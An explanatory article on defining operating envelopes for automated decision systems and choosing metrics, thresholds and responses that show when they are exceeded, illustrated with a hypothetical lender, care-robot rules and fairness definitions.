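# Choosing Metrics That Show When an Automated Decision System Has Left Its Agreed Limits

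## What an operating envelope is and what a metric must tell you

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions a person would otherwise make, such as whether to grant a loan, which patient a doctor should see first or when a car should brake. Organisations usually agree on the conditions in which the system may decide, the actions it may take and the results they will accept. Together, these limits make up its operating envelope. An envelope exit is any period or decision in which the system is outside that envelope, whether or not anyone notices. Organisations need metrics to detect these exits. A metric is a defined quantity computed from stated data, over a stated population and period. For this purpose, it only has to give the people in charge grounds for saying whether the system is inside its envelope.

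### From aircraft to decisions about people

The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where it means the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft can fly. Engineers usually plot part of it as a graph of airspeed against load factor. Load factor is lift divided by weight, so it is 1 in steady level flight and higher in a turn. *Flight maneuvering envelope*, a rule for large aeroplanes in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires the structure to be strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the envelope's boundary.

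Combinations matter because the limit on one quantity depends on the other. At speed $V$, the highest load factor a wing can reach before it stalls is roughly $n = (V/V_s)^2$, where $V_s$ is the stalling speed in level flight. An aeroplane with a stalling speed of 100 knots can therefore reach a load factor of 1.44 at 120 knots, but a level turn banked at 50 degrees needs 1.56, so it stalls in the turn. Yet 120 knots is a safe speed for level flight, and the same turn would be possible at 130 knots. Two instruments that checked speed and load separately against fixed limits would not have detected the problem.

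Aviation also distinguishes what the operator wants from what the aircraft can withstand. *Proposed MIL Standard and Handbook* (Hoh, Mitchell and colleagues, 1982), a draft for the US armed forces, defines an operational envelope by what the mission demands. A service envelope, which the contractor derives from the aircraft's limits, surrounds or coincides with the operational one. A permissible envelope includes every region the aircraft can safely encounter. A decision system's operating envelope is most like the operational envelope. It is an agreement, and a sensible agreement leaves some room between its edge and the point where harm begins. A system can therefore leave its envelope without causing harm, but the grounds on which people trusted it no longer cover what it is doing.

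Automated driving has a related idea, the operational design domain (ODD). J3016, SAE International's standard for driving automation terms, uses it to mean the operating conditions engineers designed a driving system for, including weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. The ODD is only part of the envelope. DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a methodological paper from the French transport administration, excludes hazards and the vehicle's responses to them from the ODD, because a driver would otherwise need to know in detail which hazards the car can handle to know when it might hand back control.

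DGITM also says that every descriptor in an ODD should be something the system, or equipment outside the vehicle, can measure and observe. A limit on fog is of little use to a car that cannot detect fog. In the railway industry, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a written ODD lets engineers work out which data they need to tell whether the system is inside or outside it. But an ODD limited to what the sensors can detect leaves out everything they cannot, so the system can run into trouble because of a condition nobody listed.

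Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued for extending the ODD beyond vehicles. Most audits of algorithms, she wrote, examine general properties of a system without asking where and for what it will be used, but evidence that a car is safe on a clear highway does not show that it is safe on city streets. Her proposed categories include the application, the users and the protected characteristics of the people affected. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, apply the idea to banks. Their ODD covers the software's task and scope, the data it works on, the customers it serves, the jurisdiction it operates in and the consequences of a failure. They add the actions the software may and may not take, its degree of autonomy and the controls around it. Under their approach, the claim that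 the system is reliable lapses as soon as it operates outside any of these limits. The paper is a working draft that shows how such a boundary might be written down, but not yet how well one works in use.

A single reading is often enough to detect that a car is driving in snow, but a lender cannot tell from a single application that its applicants have changed. Each application may look ordinary even when the month's applications, taken together, do not. A system can therefore be outside its envelope over a period as well as on a single decision.

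### A lender and its envelope

Suppose a lender uses software to decide applications for personal loans. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes the usual arrangement at large lenders in its handbook on credit cards: a model turns each application into a score, the software approves high scores and rejects low ones, and borderline cases go to a human underwriter. The lender here works the same way. Its figures are invented, and its envelope in plain words is this:

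- The software may decide applications for unsecured loans of up to $15,000 from adults in the three states where the lender holds a licence, provided that it has a credit-bureau file and proof of income less than 30 days old. Each month's applicants should broadly resemble the people whose repayment records the developers used to build the score.
- It may approve a score of 680 or more and decline a score below 620. Everything in between goes to an underwriter. It may not set interest rates.
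- Of the borrowers who receive a loan in any month, no more than 6 in 100 may fall 90 days behind within a year. Equally creditworthy applicants should have the same chance of approval whatever their sex, race or age.

The last sentence states a value, and nobody can check whether the system respects it until people agree on a concrete rule for what counts as respecting it.

In a hypothetical example from the OCC, a bank has past records on 2,500 borrowers and will tolerate a delinquency rate of about 6 percent. The records show that a certain cut-off score would have admitted 1,500 of them, with a delinquency rate of 5.7 percent, so the bank adopts it. The cut-off determines which applicants the bank accepts, while the 6 percent is a limit on how many of them become delinquent. Relying on the cut-off to stay within that limit assumes, as the OCC states, that future applicants will not behave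 very differently from the people in the development data.

### Three places to look

A metric can measure the system's operating conditions and inputs, its decisions or actions, or its results. Any one of these can be within the agreed limits while another is outside them.

Suppose a typing error in a software release moves the lower cut-off from 620 to 602. Some applicants whom the software should decline now go to underwriters. The mix of applicants has not changed, and the repayment ledger looks healthy because the extra loans have not had time to go bad. Only a comparison of the decisions with the agreed rule shows that the system has left its envelope. In a subtler case, the software has no error, but underwriters under pressure begin approving every referred case within seconds, although a person still formally makes each decision. Hsu and colleagues would look at how long reviewers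 take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Where the log shows reflexive acceptance, they would class the system by how it really operates, as more autonomous than its configuration suggests.

Now suppose that a large employer in one of the three states closes. Applicants look the same on the day they apply and the software follows its rules exactly, but a year later 9 borrowers in 100 are 90 days behind. The conditions the lender measures and the decisions are both in order, but the relation between score and repayment has changed. Statisticians call this a form of drift; the other form is a change in the inputs themselves.

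People are most tempted to ignore a system operating outside its envelope when results are good. For example, a comparison website starts sending the lender large numbers of students with hardly any credit history, a group almost absent from the development data. Jobs are plentiful, and only 4 in 100 fall behind. The system has been outside its envelope all year. This may not have mattered, and the lender may decide to widen the envelope, but the good year is weak evidence for doing so. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to keep robots within the conditions for which there is supporting evidence, notes that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. Most of these explanations also apply to lending.

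The lender can measure conditions and decisions the same day. Results are closer to what it cares about, but according to the OCC, credit scores predict behaviour over six months to two years, so a lender that watched only results would learn about its decisions long after making them.

### The parts of a usable metric

A statement such as "We monitor late payments" needs more detail before it is a metric. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what an organisation should specify for each condition it monitors: the assumption or constraint at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold or rule that marks a loss of validity, the required response and its deadline, and the authority who confirms or resolves the event. The threshold is the value that the organisation treats as a sign that the system has left its operating envelope.

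That list is for robots, where a monitor typically reads one machine at one moment. A lender computes its quantities over groups of people, so it must also specify which people and what period. Suppose the lender has 10,000 loans that are a year old, and 800 of them, or 8 percent, are 90 days behind, which is well over the limit. It then makes 10,000 new loans in a quarter. Hardly any of these can be 90 days behind yet, so the rate across all loans falls to about 4 percent and the alarm stops, even though no borrower has caught up on payments. The lender can avoid this error by counting only loans made in the same month, and only after each has run for a year.

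With every part filled in, three of the lender's metrics might look like this.

| Part | Conditions | Decisions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of applicants with under two years of credit history | Number of borderline applications approved without an underwriter | Share of borrowers who fell 90 days behind |
| Data source | Credit-bureau files | Decision log, matched with underwriters' sign-offs | Repayment ledger |
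| Population | All complete applications | All applications scoring 620 to 679 | All loans made in one month |
| Time window | Past seven days | Past day | First twelve months of each loan |
| Threshold | Above 25 percent | Above zero | Above 6 percent |
| Response | Send all such applicants to underwriters | Suspend automatic approvals | Stop automatic approvals in the worst-hit group and review the cut-offs |
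| Deadline | Two working days | One hour | Ten working days |
| Person responsible | Head of underwriting | Duty operations manager | Chief credit officer |

The deadline is the easiest part to leave out. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls anomaly detection ineffective if the response comes after safe intervention has become infeasible, and a lender cannot easily recover money it has paid out. If the software approves 400 loans a day, a fault that staff catch at a daily check has affected about 400 borrowers. By a monthly check, it has affected about 12,000. The survey adds that monitors also fail because of stale information, gaps in coverage, wrong thresholds or too many alerts. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what happens when the credit-bureau feed stops and the first column of the table cannot be computed.

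### False alarms and missed exits

Even a complete metric can raise false alarms or miss exits. A false alarm occurs when a metric signals an exit while the system is still inside its envelope. Suppose new students apply for loans each September and raise the share of applicants with short credit histories to 27 percent for a week. The metric crosses its threshold, but the system is still inside its envelope because the development data contained the same rise. A missed exit is one that no metric signals. If applicants with long credit histories start sending forged proof of income, none of the three metrics above will react until the loans go bad. Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

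Missed exits are harder to see than false alarms because they produce no signal, which leaves nothing to count. Every false alarm leaves a record, since someone responds to it and finds nothing wrong.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, describes this problem in *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020). His example is a car designed for Las Vegas, for dry weather and perhaps light rain. When it occasionally snows there, the car is outside its operational design domain (ODD), even though it has not left the city or made an error. He proposes measuring how thoroughly testing covers the ODD, how often vehicles leave it, and what fraction of those violations the vehicle itself detects. He considers the last measure potentially crucial, because a car that does not detect that it has left its ODD may be driving unsafely.

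Write $D$ for the exits that the system detects and $M$ for those it misses. The fraction is

$$\frac{D}{D+M}$$

and the trouble is $M$. As Koopman observes, it is hard to build a detector for the violations that the vehicle cannot detect. His way round this is root-cause analysis: after each failure or incident, investigators ask whether an undetected violation was among the causes. Suppose a fleet detects 40 violations in a year and investigators find 10 more behind incidents. The fraction appears to be 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. But that counts only the missed exits that ended badly enough for someone to investigate. If just one in five does, the true number missed is 50, and the fraction is 40 out of 90, about 44 percent. Nobody knows the "one in five" either. The method gives an upper bound on how well detection works, provided that the investigators have correctly identified the violations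 they found.

Koopman also looks for indirect evidence. If a car often fails to move as planned, its motion system may be at fault, or the ODD description may have left out a surface such as cobblestones. If it often mispredicts what other road users will do, the description may lack a class of road user, such as runners in formation near a military base. He accepts an incomplete description as long as the vehicle can always detect when something has forced it out of the ODD.

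$M$ is even harder to estimate for the lender. Bad loans eventually show up in the ledger and can be investigated, but when the software wrongly declines a creditworthy applicant, the applicant goes elsewhere and no incident prompts an investigation.

A partial remedy is to create exits on purpose, so that the total is known. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally slipping harmless but materially wrong proposals in front of human reviewers and measuring how many they catch. The lender could test its software the same way, with applications from a state where it has no licence or with proof of income that is two months old. This gives the fraction of planted exits that are caught, but it covers only the kinds of exit that somebody thought to plant.

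## Turning an agreed value into a condition that can be checked

The lender has promised that equally creditworthy applicants will have the same chance of approval. Before this promise can be tested, someone has to decide who counts as equally creditworthy, how much two approval rates can differ and still count as "the same", and which applicants and months to compare. These decisions produce a norm, a concrete rule that people have agreed will count as respecting a value in a given context. Researchers have proposed several methods for turning values into norms, and norms into conditions a program can test.

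### A glass box around a mortgage decision

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes setting limits on a system's inputs and outputs without examining what happens in between, so the same limits can apply to a neural network or a set of hand-written rules. In an interpretation stage, people translate values into norms, and norms into requirements on inputs and outputs. In an observation stage, they use monitoring, simulation or formal proof to check whether the system meets those requirements.

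Two relations link an agreed value to a requirement that can be checked. "X counts as Y in context C" connects a norm to a value, and "X is done for the sake of Y" connects a requirement to the norm it serves. In a mortgage application, for example, the people involved might agree that disclosing only what the tax agency already knows counts as respecting the customer's privacy. For the sake of that norm, the system would accept only those kinds of data. An engineer who later wonders why a useful-looking field is missing can trace the requirement back to the norm and the value behind it.

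Fairness in a mortgage decision can mean several things, and each needs its own norms. Between bank and customer, it can mean that the bank does not run a high risk of losing its money and that a customer who can afford a mortgage gets one. Between customers, it can mean that people in comparable situations get the same decision. Over time, it can mean that the bank does not change its policy drastically overnight without warning.

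Under the first of two norms, the bank should grant a customer a mortgage if the loan is less than 70 percent of the property's execution value, roughly what a forced sale would bring in, because the bank could then sell the property, pay its costs and still recover the loan. Under the second, it should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are less than 30 percent of the customer's expected income, because the customer can then afford them. For a house with an execution value of $200,000 and a customer who earns $3,000 a month, the limits are a loan of $140,000 and monthly payments of $900.

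The right metric depends on which decision a norm forbids. As Aler Tubella and colleagues explain, the 30 percent norm only forbids refusing a loan when payments would take less than 30 percent of income. The bank may still lend to someone whose payments would take 40 percent of a very large income, since plenty may be left over. A metric for this norm should therefore count refusals below 30 percent. Counting approvals above 30 percent would raise a false alarm whenever the bank lent to such a customer.

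The wording also lets a customer qualify by passing only one test. Suppose her payments would take 20 percent of her income, but the loan is 95 percent of the execution value. Under the affordability norm, the bank should lend. The property norm only describes when to lend, so it gives the bank no ground for refusing. If the bank meant customers to pass both tests, it has to join them with "and". In the Glass-Box method, how people combine norms is part of how they interpret the value.

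For fairness between customers, the authors suggest that people in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. They point out that the choice of criteria can introduce bias. If the bank compares income over the next year, a permanent employee and a temporary one on the same salary are alike. If it compares expected income over ten years, the permanent employee's is higher, because the temporary one cannot guarantee an income for that long.

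Any sharp cut-off violates this norm if the norm is applied strictly. Suppose the bank refuses everyone whose payments exceed 30 percent of income. With payments of $900, an applicant who earns $3,010 gets the loan and one who earns $20 less does not. Moving the cut-off would create the same problem for another pair. A bank that uses cut-offs has to tolerate some mismatched pairs, so this metric needs a threshold above zero.

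Some norms are also much harder to check than others. Aler Tubella and colleagues take two conditions from earlier work: a machine must be able to verify the norm with the time and resources available, and the check must be fast and use little enough computing power to run at any moment. The 30 percent norm meets both, since each check needs only one application. The norm of treating similar customers alike needs data on many applicants in the same period and region, and they consider it very inefficient to compare each decision with every earlier one. Ten thousand decisions make about 50 million pairs, which is not many for a modern computer, so deciding which customers are similar is probably the harder part. This norm can also be easier to build in than to monitor. A bank can train a neural network on past decisions so that it tends to treat similar cases alike, but it is difficult to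 confirm that the network's decisions never deviate from the norm by more than a given percentage.

The bank may also want its interest rates to be fair. One possible norm is a cap on mortgage rates at 1.5 times the central bank's rate. When the central bank's rate is 4 percent, the cap is 6 percent, which leaves 2 points for the bank's costs, risk and profit. At 1 percent, the cap is 1.5 percent, which leaves half a point. At zero, the cap is also zero, so every mortgage with any interest breaks the norm, even if the bank treats its customers as it did before. Setting the cap 2 points above the central bank's rate avoids this, but the authors think that formula may be too loose to guarantee much fairness. Neither cap would stop the bank from charging one customer 4.5 percent and a similar customer 6 percent.

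The multiplied cap fails because its context has changed. It counted as fair in the paper's "usual" circumstances, which do not include a central bank rate near zero. An organisation that adopts such a norm should write the context into its ODD, for example as a central bank rate of at least 2 percent, and monitor it like any other operating condition. Otherwise the metric will keep producing values even when the agreement it is based on no longer applies.

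Observation can establish that a system meets its requirements, but the step from norm to value rests on people's agreement, and different people might have agreed on something else. Aler Tubella and colleagues' claim that a system which stays inside the box is guaranteed to adhere to the value is therefore true only in a limited sense. Their mortgage case is a thought experiment, and they left a formal language for the requirements and a working implementation to later research.

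### Four levels with a decision at each

The AI Ethics Impact Group, a German-led group of philosophers, engineers and social scientists, divided the process differently in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). Its VCIO model has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern that should guide action. Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates a value. People usually cannot observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they use indicators, which the group words as questions. Observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst.

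Here is justice carried down all four levels, using one of the many branches in the group's own table:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Justice |
| Criterion | Assessment of the possible sources of bias |
| Indicator | Has anyone analysed the training data for potential biases? |
| Best observable | Yes, with demographic parity, equality of odds and equality of opportunity all secured |

According to the AI Ethics Impact Group, nobody can deduce a lower level from the one above it, so people have to deliberate again and make a value judgement at every step. The group illustrates this with a lake. Everyone may agree on sustainability, and even on water quality, but people who drink from the lake want water fit to drink, while those who fish in it want water that feeds fish. Both can use the amount of phosphate as an indicator. Drinking water should contain less phosphate than is best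 for the fish, so the two groups can accept the same accurate measurement and still disagree about whether a drop in phosphate is an improvement.

To settle such conflicts, the group proposes that a regulator rank the values for a particular use, for instance in negotiation with everyone affected, or that users choose according to their own preferences. Either way, the group treats indicators as necessary conditions, so good documentation cannot make up for a failure to look for bias.

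VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022) later turned the model in the original report into a published specification. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, led the group together with the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. In an article about the project, VDE (2022) compared the resulting grades, from A to G, with the energy labels on household appliances.

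Such a label helps a buyer compare products but is less useful for detecting when a system has left its envelope. Most of the indicators concern what an organisation has done, such as whether it documented its data or consulted the people affected, and the answers may stay the same for a year while the system's behaviour changes. To turn an observable into a metric, the lender would still have to add a population, a time window, a threshold and a response.

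### Choosing between definitions of fairness

A lender often cannot do what the best answer in the justice table requires. Demographic parity means approving the same share of applicants in every group. Equality of odds means that approval rates are equal across groups for people who would repay, and also equal across groups for people who would not. Equality of opportunity requires this only for people who would repay.

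Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans. In group A, 800 would repay, and in group B, 500 would. These shares are the groups' base rates. The software approves 90 percent of those who would repay and 10 percent of those who would not, in both groups, so it satisfies equality of odds exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Applicants who would fall behind | 200 | 500 |
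| Approved, and repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved, and fall behind | 20 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 74% | 50% |
| Share of approved borrowers who fall behind | 2.7% | 10% |

The approval rates are 24 points apart, so the software violates demographic parity. This has nothing to do with the particular numbers. Write $p$ for the share of a group who would repay, $t$ for the approval rate among them and $f$ for the approval rate among everyone else. The group's overall approval rate is $pt + (1-p)f$. If $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, the gap between the groups is

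$$(p_A - p_B)(t - f)$$

which here is 0.3 times 0.8, or 0.24. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if $t = f$. In that last case the software approves people who would repay no more often than people who would not, and the lender might as well draw lots.

The lender could instead make the approval rates equal. If it approved 620 people in each group, it would make the same number of loans as before. But only 500 people in group B would repay, so at least 120 loans would go bad, even if the lender could predict perfectly who would repay. That is 9.7 percent of all 1,240 loans, above its limit of 6 percent. If it approved 500 people in each group, it could avoid bad loans with perfect predictions, but it would violate equality of opportunity by accepting every creditworthy applicant in group B and turning away 300 of the 800 in group A.

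A third idea of fairness is that approved borrowers should fall behind equally often in both groups. The software in the table fails this too, since 2.7 percent fall behind in group A and 10 percent in group B. Across both groups, 70 of 1,240 approved borrowers fall behind, or 5.6 percent, which is within the lender's limit on results, though the rate in group B alone is far above it. The lender's envelope as written applies the limit to all borrowers together, so this is not an envelope exit. It would be one if the limit applied to each group separately.

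The choice of definition therefore determines which events count as exits from the agreed limits. A 24-point gap in approval rates is a serious exit under demographic parity but not an exit under equality of odds, which is the definition closest to the lender's promise to equally creditworthy applicants.

Lower repayment in group B may result from past discrimination in wages or housing, in which case a norm that takes the base rates as given would perpetuate that injustice. But a loan that someone cannot repay usually leaves them worse off, and a lender that ignores ability to repay will make more such loans. Aler Tubella and colleagues mention demographic parity and equal odds as competing interpretations of fairness, and say that designers must make their choice explicit, guided by the law and the field of use. Designers can use statistics to measure the drawbacks of each choice, but not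 to decide between them. The example also assumes that the lender knows who would have repaid, although it never learns this about the people it declines.

### How far a single failure should spread

An organisation that measures several aspects of a value also has to decide how to combine them. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand address this in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), which extends the VCIO model. They add a level of principles between values and criteria, because a value describes a desirable state but not what a developer should do. In their version, the value of well-being leads to the principle of enhancing autonomy, then to the criterion of enhancing human decision-making. The indicator is whether the system encourages users to make decisions, and the best answer is that it fully supports them in deciding for themselves.

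Assessors grade each indicator from A to G, then combine those grades into one for each criterion, and the criterion grades into one for each value. A system that does badly enough on a "negative anchor" indicator fails the whole criterion, however well it does elsewhere. In the original scheme, only a G counts as failure. Martin and colleagues argue that in some uses a D should be enough, and that the failure should sometimes carry further up. In their example, a hypothetical robot that searches for radiological hazards gets a D for protection against attacks, where they consider a C the minimum. On the same evidence, the robot gets a B for well-being if the failure stops at the criterion and a D if it carries all the way up.

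They also imagine that this robot detects people of colour 50 percent of the time and other people 95 percent of the time. If one person in ten in the danger zone is a person of colour, the robot still finds 90.5 percent of people overall, which looks good. Since lives may depend on being found, Martin and colleagues argue that the failure should count against the whole value of justice. For an app that swaps faces in photographs and works less well when the two people differ in skin colour, they think the failure could reasonably count only against the criterion, as long as users can see the low grade. Their reasoning seems right, and it applies to lending, where a good average can hide bad treatment of one group. But it means the final grade partly reflects someone's view of how much is at stake.

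### Rules with exceptions

A robot that has found someone on the floor has to decide whether to call for help, and grades are of little use for that decision. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process for writing these kinds of norm, abbreviated to SLEEC, so that a machine can follow them from minute to minute. Developers list what the agent can perceive and do, work out rules with the people concerned, check the rules for faults, build them into the agent, and verify that the agent obeys them. If a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one or end the project.

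A SLEEC rule specifies how a system must respond to an event and, where needed, how soon. It can also include exceptions, called defeaters, which begin with "unless" and may specify a different response. To turn a principle into a rule, people look for a measurable proxy for it. For human autonomy, they might choose the user's assent, which a robot can detect by voice recognition.

The authors' example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. In plain words, its rules are:

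- At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case remind them later.
- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for a set time.

The paper's table lists that set time as four minutes and its text as three, but the rules conflict either way. Suppose the user falls at noon and tells the robot not to call anyone, and the smoke alarm goes off thirty seconds later. The robot must then call by two and a half minutes past noon, but it must not call before three minutes past, or four if the table is right.

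Each rule is sensible alone, but it is easy to overlook how two rules interact when ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users all contribute them. The researchers translate the rules into a formal language that represents time. A program called a model checker then searches for pairs of rules that an agent cannot always obey together, and for redundant pairs, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

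Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. Even if the alarm sounds immediately after the fall, the robot then has a minute left to call once the ban ends. This removes the conflict but weakens the user's refusal, which now holds for only one minute. An exception for smoke would also have solved the problem, and would have kept the longer ban for falls without a fire. Calinescu and colleagues do give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how the finished robot applies its rules. Choosing a repair means deciding how much a refusal should count, so they have good reason to insist that developers resolve such faults together with the people concerned.

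A worse fault in the fall rule is that it forbids the robot to call for help when the person is unconscious. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot registers no assent and the exception applies. Assent was a reasonable proxy for autonomy, but the rule fails here because it treats silence as a refusal.

A second program found this fault by analysing the whole set of rules at once. It also uses two lists that people draw up, one of behaviour the agent must never show and one of functions that must always remain possible. Since emergency help is part of the robot's purpose, the program could report that under these rules an unresponsive person on the floor would never get it. In the corrected rule, the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new ability to measure responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting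 whether anyone answers.

Verification then checks a design against the corrected rules. In one example, engineers have let the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The verification tool produced a counterexample in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and two more to call for help, which exceeds the four-minute limit. Once the robot is in use, the same rule can serve as a metric with little change, by measuring the time from detecting a fall to calling for help against a threshold of four minutes.

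Such a metric starts only when the robot detects a fall. If someone falls behind a sofa, out of the camera's view, the robot follows every rule but no help comes. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that connecting concepts such as assent to sensor readings is hard. They add that consent may hold for days or weeks, whereas a robot processes its readings in fractions of a second, so developers also have to decide how often it should ask for consent again.

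The lender could use the same form of rule. One rule might require an underwriter to decide every application with a score from 620 to 679, and another might require that every applicant get an answer within 24 hours. On a Saturday with no underwriter on duty, the software cannot satisfy both. It is better for the lender to find this conflict with a model checker than in a log of borderline loans that the software approved alone because the deadline was about to pass.

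### What a system can do and what it ought to do

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Meaningful human control* that the usual operational design domain (ODD) concentrates on the conditions in which a system can operate and neglects those in which it ought to. They call their extended version a moral ODD. A hammer, for example, can injure a person but ought to be used to drive nails. Common sense makes that difference clear, and the user is responsible for respecting it.

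The difference is much less clear for their example of software that scores job applicants on the facial expressions, words and tone of voice in a recorded interview. The employer may hope to reduce discrimination and attract more applicants, while the applicants may care more about controlling how they present themselves.

Aler Tubella and colleagues give a similar example from lending. A couple qualifies for a mortgage today but is expecting a child and plans to work part-time afterwards, which would cut their income to 75 percent of its present level. Payments that take 30 percent of their income now would then take 40 percent. Software that read the couple's bank statements could perhaps detect the pregnancy and predict repayment better. It is less clear that it should, because the couple may regard the pregnancy as private and much can change before the birth. The norm that limits disclosure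 to what the tax agency knows is a compromise between privacy and accurate prediction, and it puts the pregnancy outside the envelope however well it predicts repayment. They add that customers who want more privacy might choose another bank, which would lend more cautiously because it knew less about them.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend defining a moral operational design domain (ODD) by mapping the setting in which the system will operate, then studying the moral reasons that matter there through case reviews, interviews and workshops. Designers can enforce the technical limits with methods borrowed from aviation, where flight envelope protection blocks commands that would take an aircraft outside its limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce. Designers can set probabilistic guarantees on a system's outcomes, but these may not hold in real use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues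 expect the moral boundary to stay blurred because people disagree and some of what matters morally is hard to measure. They say that checking whether a system is inside the boundary won't give a simple yes or no, and that people must be able to decide when to depart from the boundary, or not to use the system at all.

A blurred boundary is awkward for anyone choosing metrics, because a measurement is either above a threshold or not. But a sharp threshold can be useful if crossing it starts a discussion. The lender might agree that when approval rates for equally creditworthy men and women differ by more than 5 percentage points, the chief credit officer must hold a review within ten working days. The threshold determines when a review is required, and the reviewers decide whether anything is wrong. If crossing the threshold automatically changed the cut-offs, the moral judgement would depend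 entirely on that number, which is unlikely to be good enough.

### Who takes part in the agreement

All of these methods depend on people reaching an agreement, but most descriptions of them include little about how people in a meeting arrive at a number. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried this in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), using an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition with sudden flare-ups. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up from a questionnaire and three sensors, then advises the patient. The researchers reduced its advice to three options: care at home without medication, self-treatment with medication, or contacting a health professional the same day.

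The researchers first discussed experiences of COPD care with health workers and two patients, and wrote three short scenarios based on what they heard. Three colleagues from their own institute then discussed the scenarios, and from this the researchers drew ten values, including patient autonomy, patient well-being, fairness and pressure on healthcare. One disagreement was over whether the app should ask if a patient smokes. The question might make people feel judged and less willing to answer honestly, but without it the app might treat symptoms without addressing their cause.

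A pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD took part in a second workshop. By then the researchers had broken three of the values down into measurable factors, such as pain and stress, each with a five-point scale. The participants chose the factors that mattered most and placed coloured chips on the scales to show which advice was acceptable at each level. They also added shortness of breath, a main symptom of COPD that was missing from the researchers' list. It had no scale, so they used the one for urgency.

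The group also refused to let the app take staff shortages into account, because a shortage should not limit the care a patient receives. Yet pressure on healthcare was one of the three values the workshop was meant to specify. When factors led to different advice, the group wanted the app to give the most cautious advice. This is a natural choice for people who treat patients, but each added factor makes the app more likely to send a patient to the doctor. If each factor independently led to that advice on 5 percent of days, the app would give it on about 14 percent of days with three factors and about 40 percent with ten. A participant in the earlier workshop, however, had said that a patient should not go to the doctor for every cough.

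Each workshop had three people, so these results show that the procedure can produce definite ranges, but not that the ranges are right or that another group would choose the same ones. Ziegfeld and colleagues present the workshops as a first test of the method and call for more representative participants. They leave open how to turn such discussions into quantities for a mathematical model, and how to reconcile patients with health insurers, whose priorities may conflict. No insurer took part. Agreement is easier to reach when the people who would object are absent, so a record of who agreed to a norm should also name the affected groups that had no say. For the lender, these would probably include the applicants it declines.

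The participants' unspoken assumptions are another weakness. They gave little weight to shortages partly because shortages are uncommon in COPD care, and one participant remarked that cancer care would be quite different. The researchers recommend writing such assumptions down. In the Glass-Box approach, these assumptions are part of the context in which the norm counts as respecting the value, and an organisation can monitor many of them.

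### Whether a finite set of rules can be enough

Alan Turing, the mathematician and computing pioneer, argued that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Calinescu and colleagues quote him and accept the difficulty. Adding exceptions to a rule helps, but each exception can need exceptions of its own, as happened with the fall rule, and there is no obvious point at which to stop. The researchers call for better ways of negotiating priorities, formal criteria for deciding when a set of rules is sufficient, and agents that can adapt to new norms in use. These are plans for research and do not yet answer Turing's objection.

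As a safeguard, their process has developers cancel the project if people cannot agree on the rules, or if removing objectionable abilities leaves the agent useless. The paper counts cancellation as a good outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues instead leave people responsible for the cases that the boundary does not settle. The Glass-Box paper makes a smaller claim. It says repeatedly that its mortgage norms may not be the best ones, and that what matters is that everyone can see which norms the bank has adopted and argue about them.

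An operating envelope also needs fewer rules than Turing's objection implies. The lender has to describe only the loans that the software may decide, and send every other request to a person. A narrower envelope needs fewer rules but leaves more work for underwriters.

This works only if the software can recognise a case that its rules were not meant for. The unconscious person on the floor was such a case, but the robot treated it as an ordinary refusal, for which the rules gave a clear answer. The checking program exposed the fault because someone had listed emergency help among the functions that must remain possible, but that list cannot cover everything either. The lender can look for similar faults by asking underwriters to read a random sample of decisions that satisfied every norm and mark any they would not defend to the applicant.

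## Measures that miss the value they stand for

A lender can agree on a sensible norm, word it well and still measure the wrong thing. For example, it might limit how many borrowers fall 90 days behind within a year, partly to protect people from loans they cannot afford. Nobody can observe affordability directly, so the lender counts late payments as a proxy, a measurable substitute. Under this metric, a borrower who keeps up with payments by skipping meals counts as a success, and so does one who first misses a payment in month thirteen.

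### Testing whether a metric captures its concept

Construct validity is the degree to which a metric captures the concept it is meant to measure. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a paper on measuring bias in language software, gives the example of an IQ test, which is valid to the degree that differences in scores correspond to differences in intelligence. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree. A query on the lender's repayment ledger is highly reliable because it gives the same answer every time, but it could still be a poor measure of affordability.

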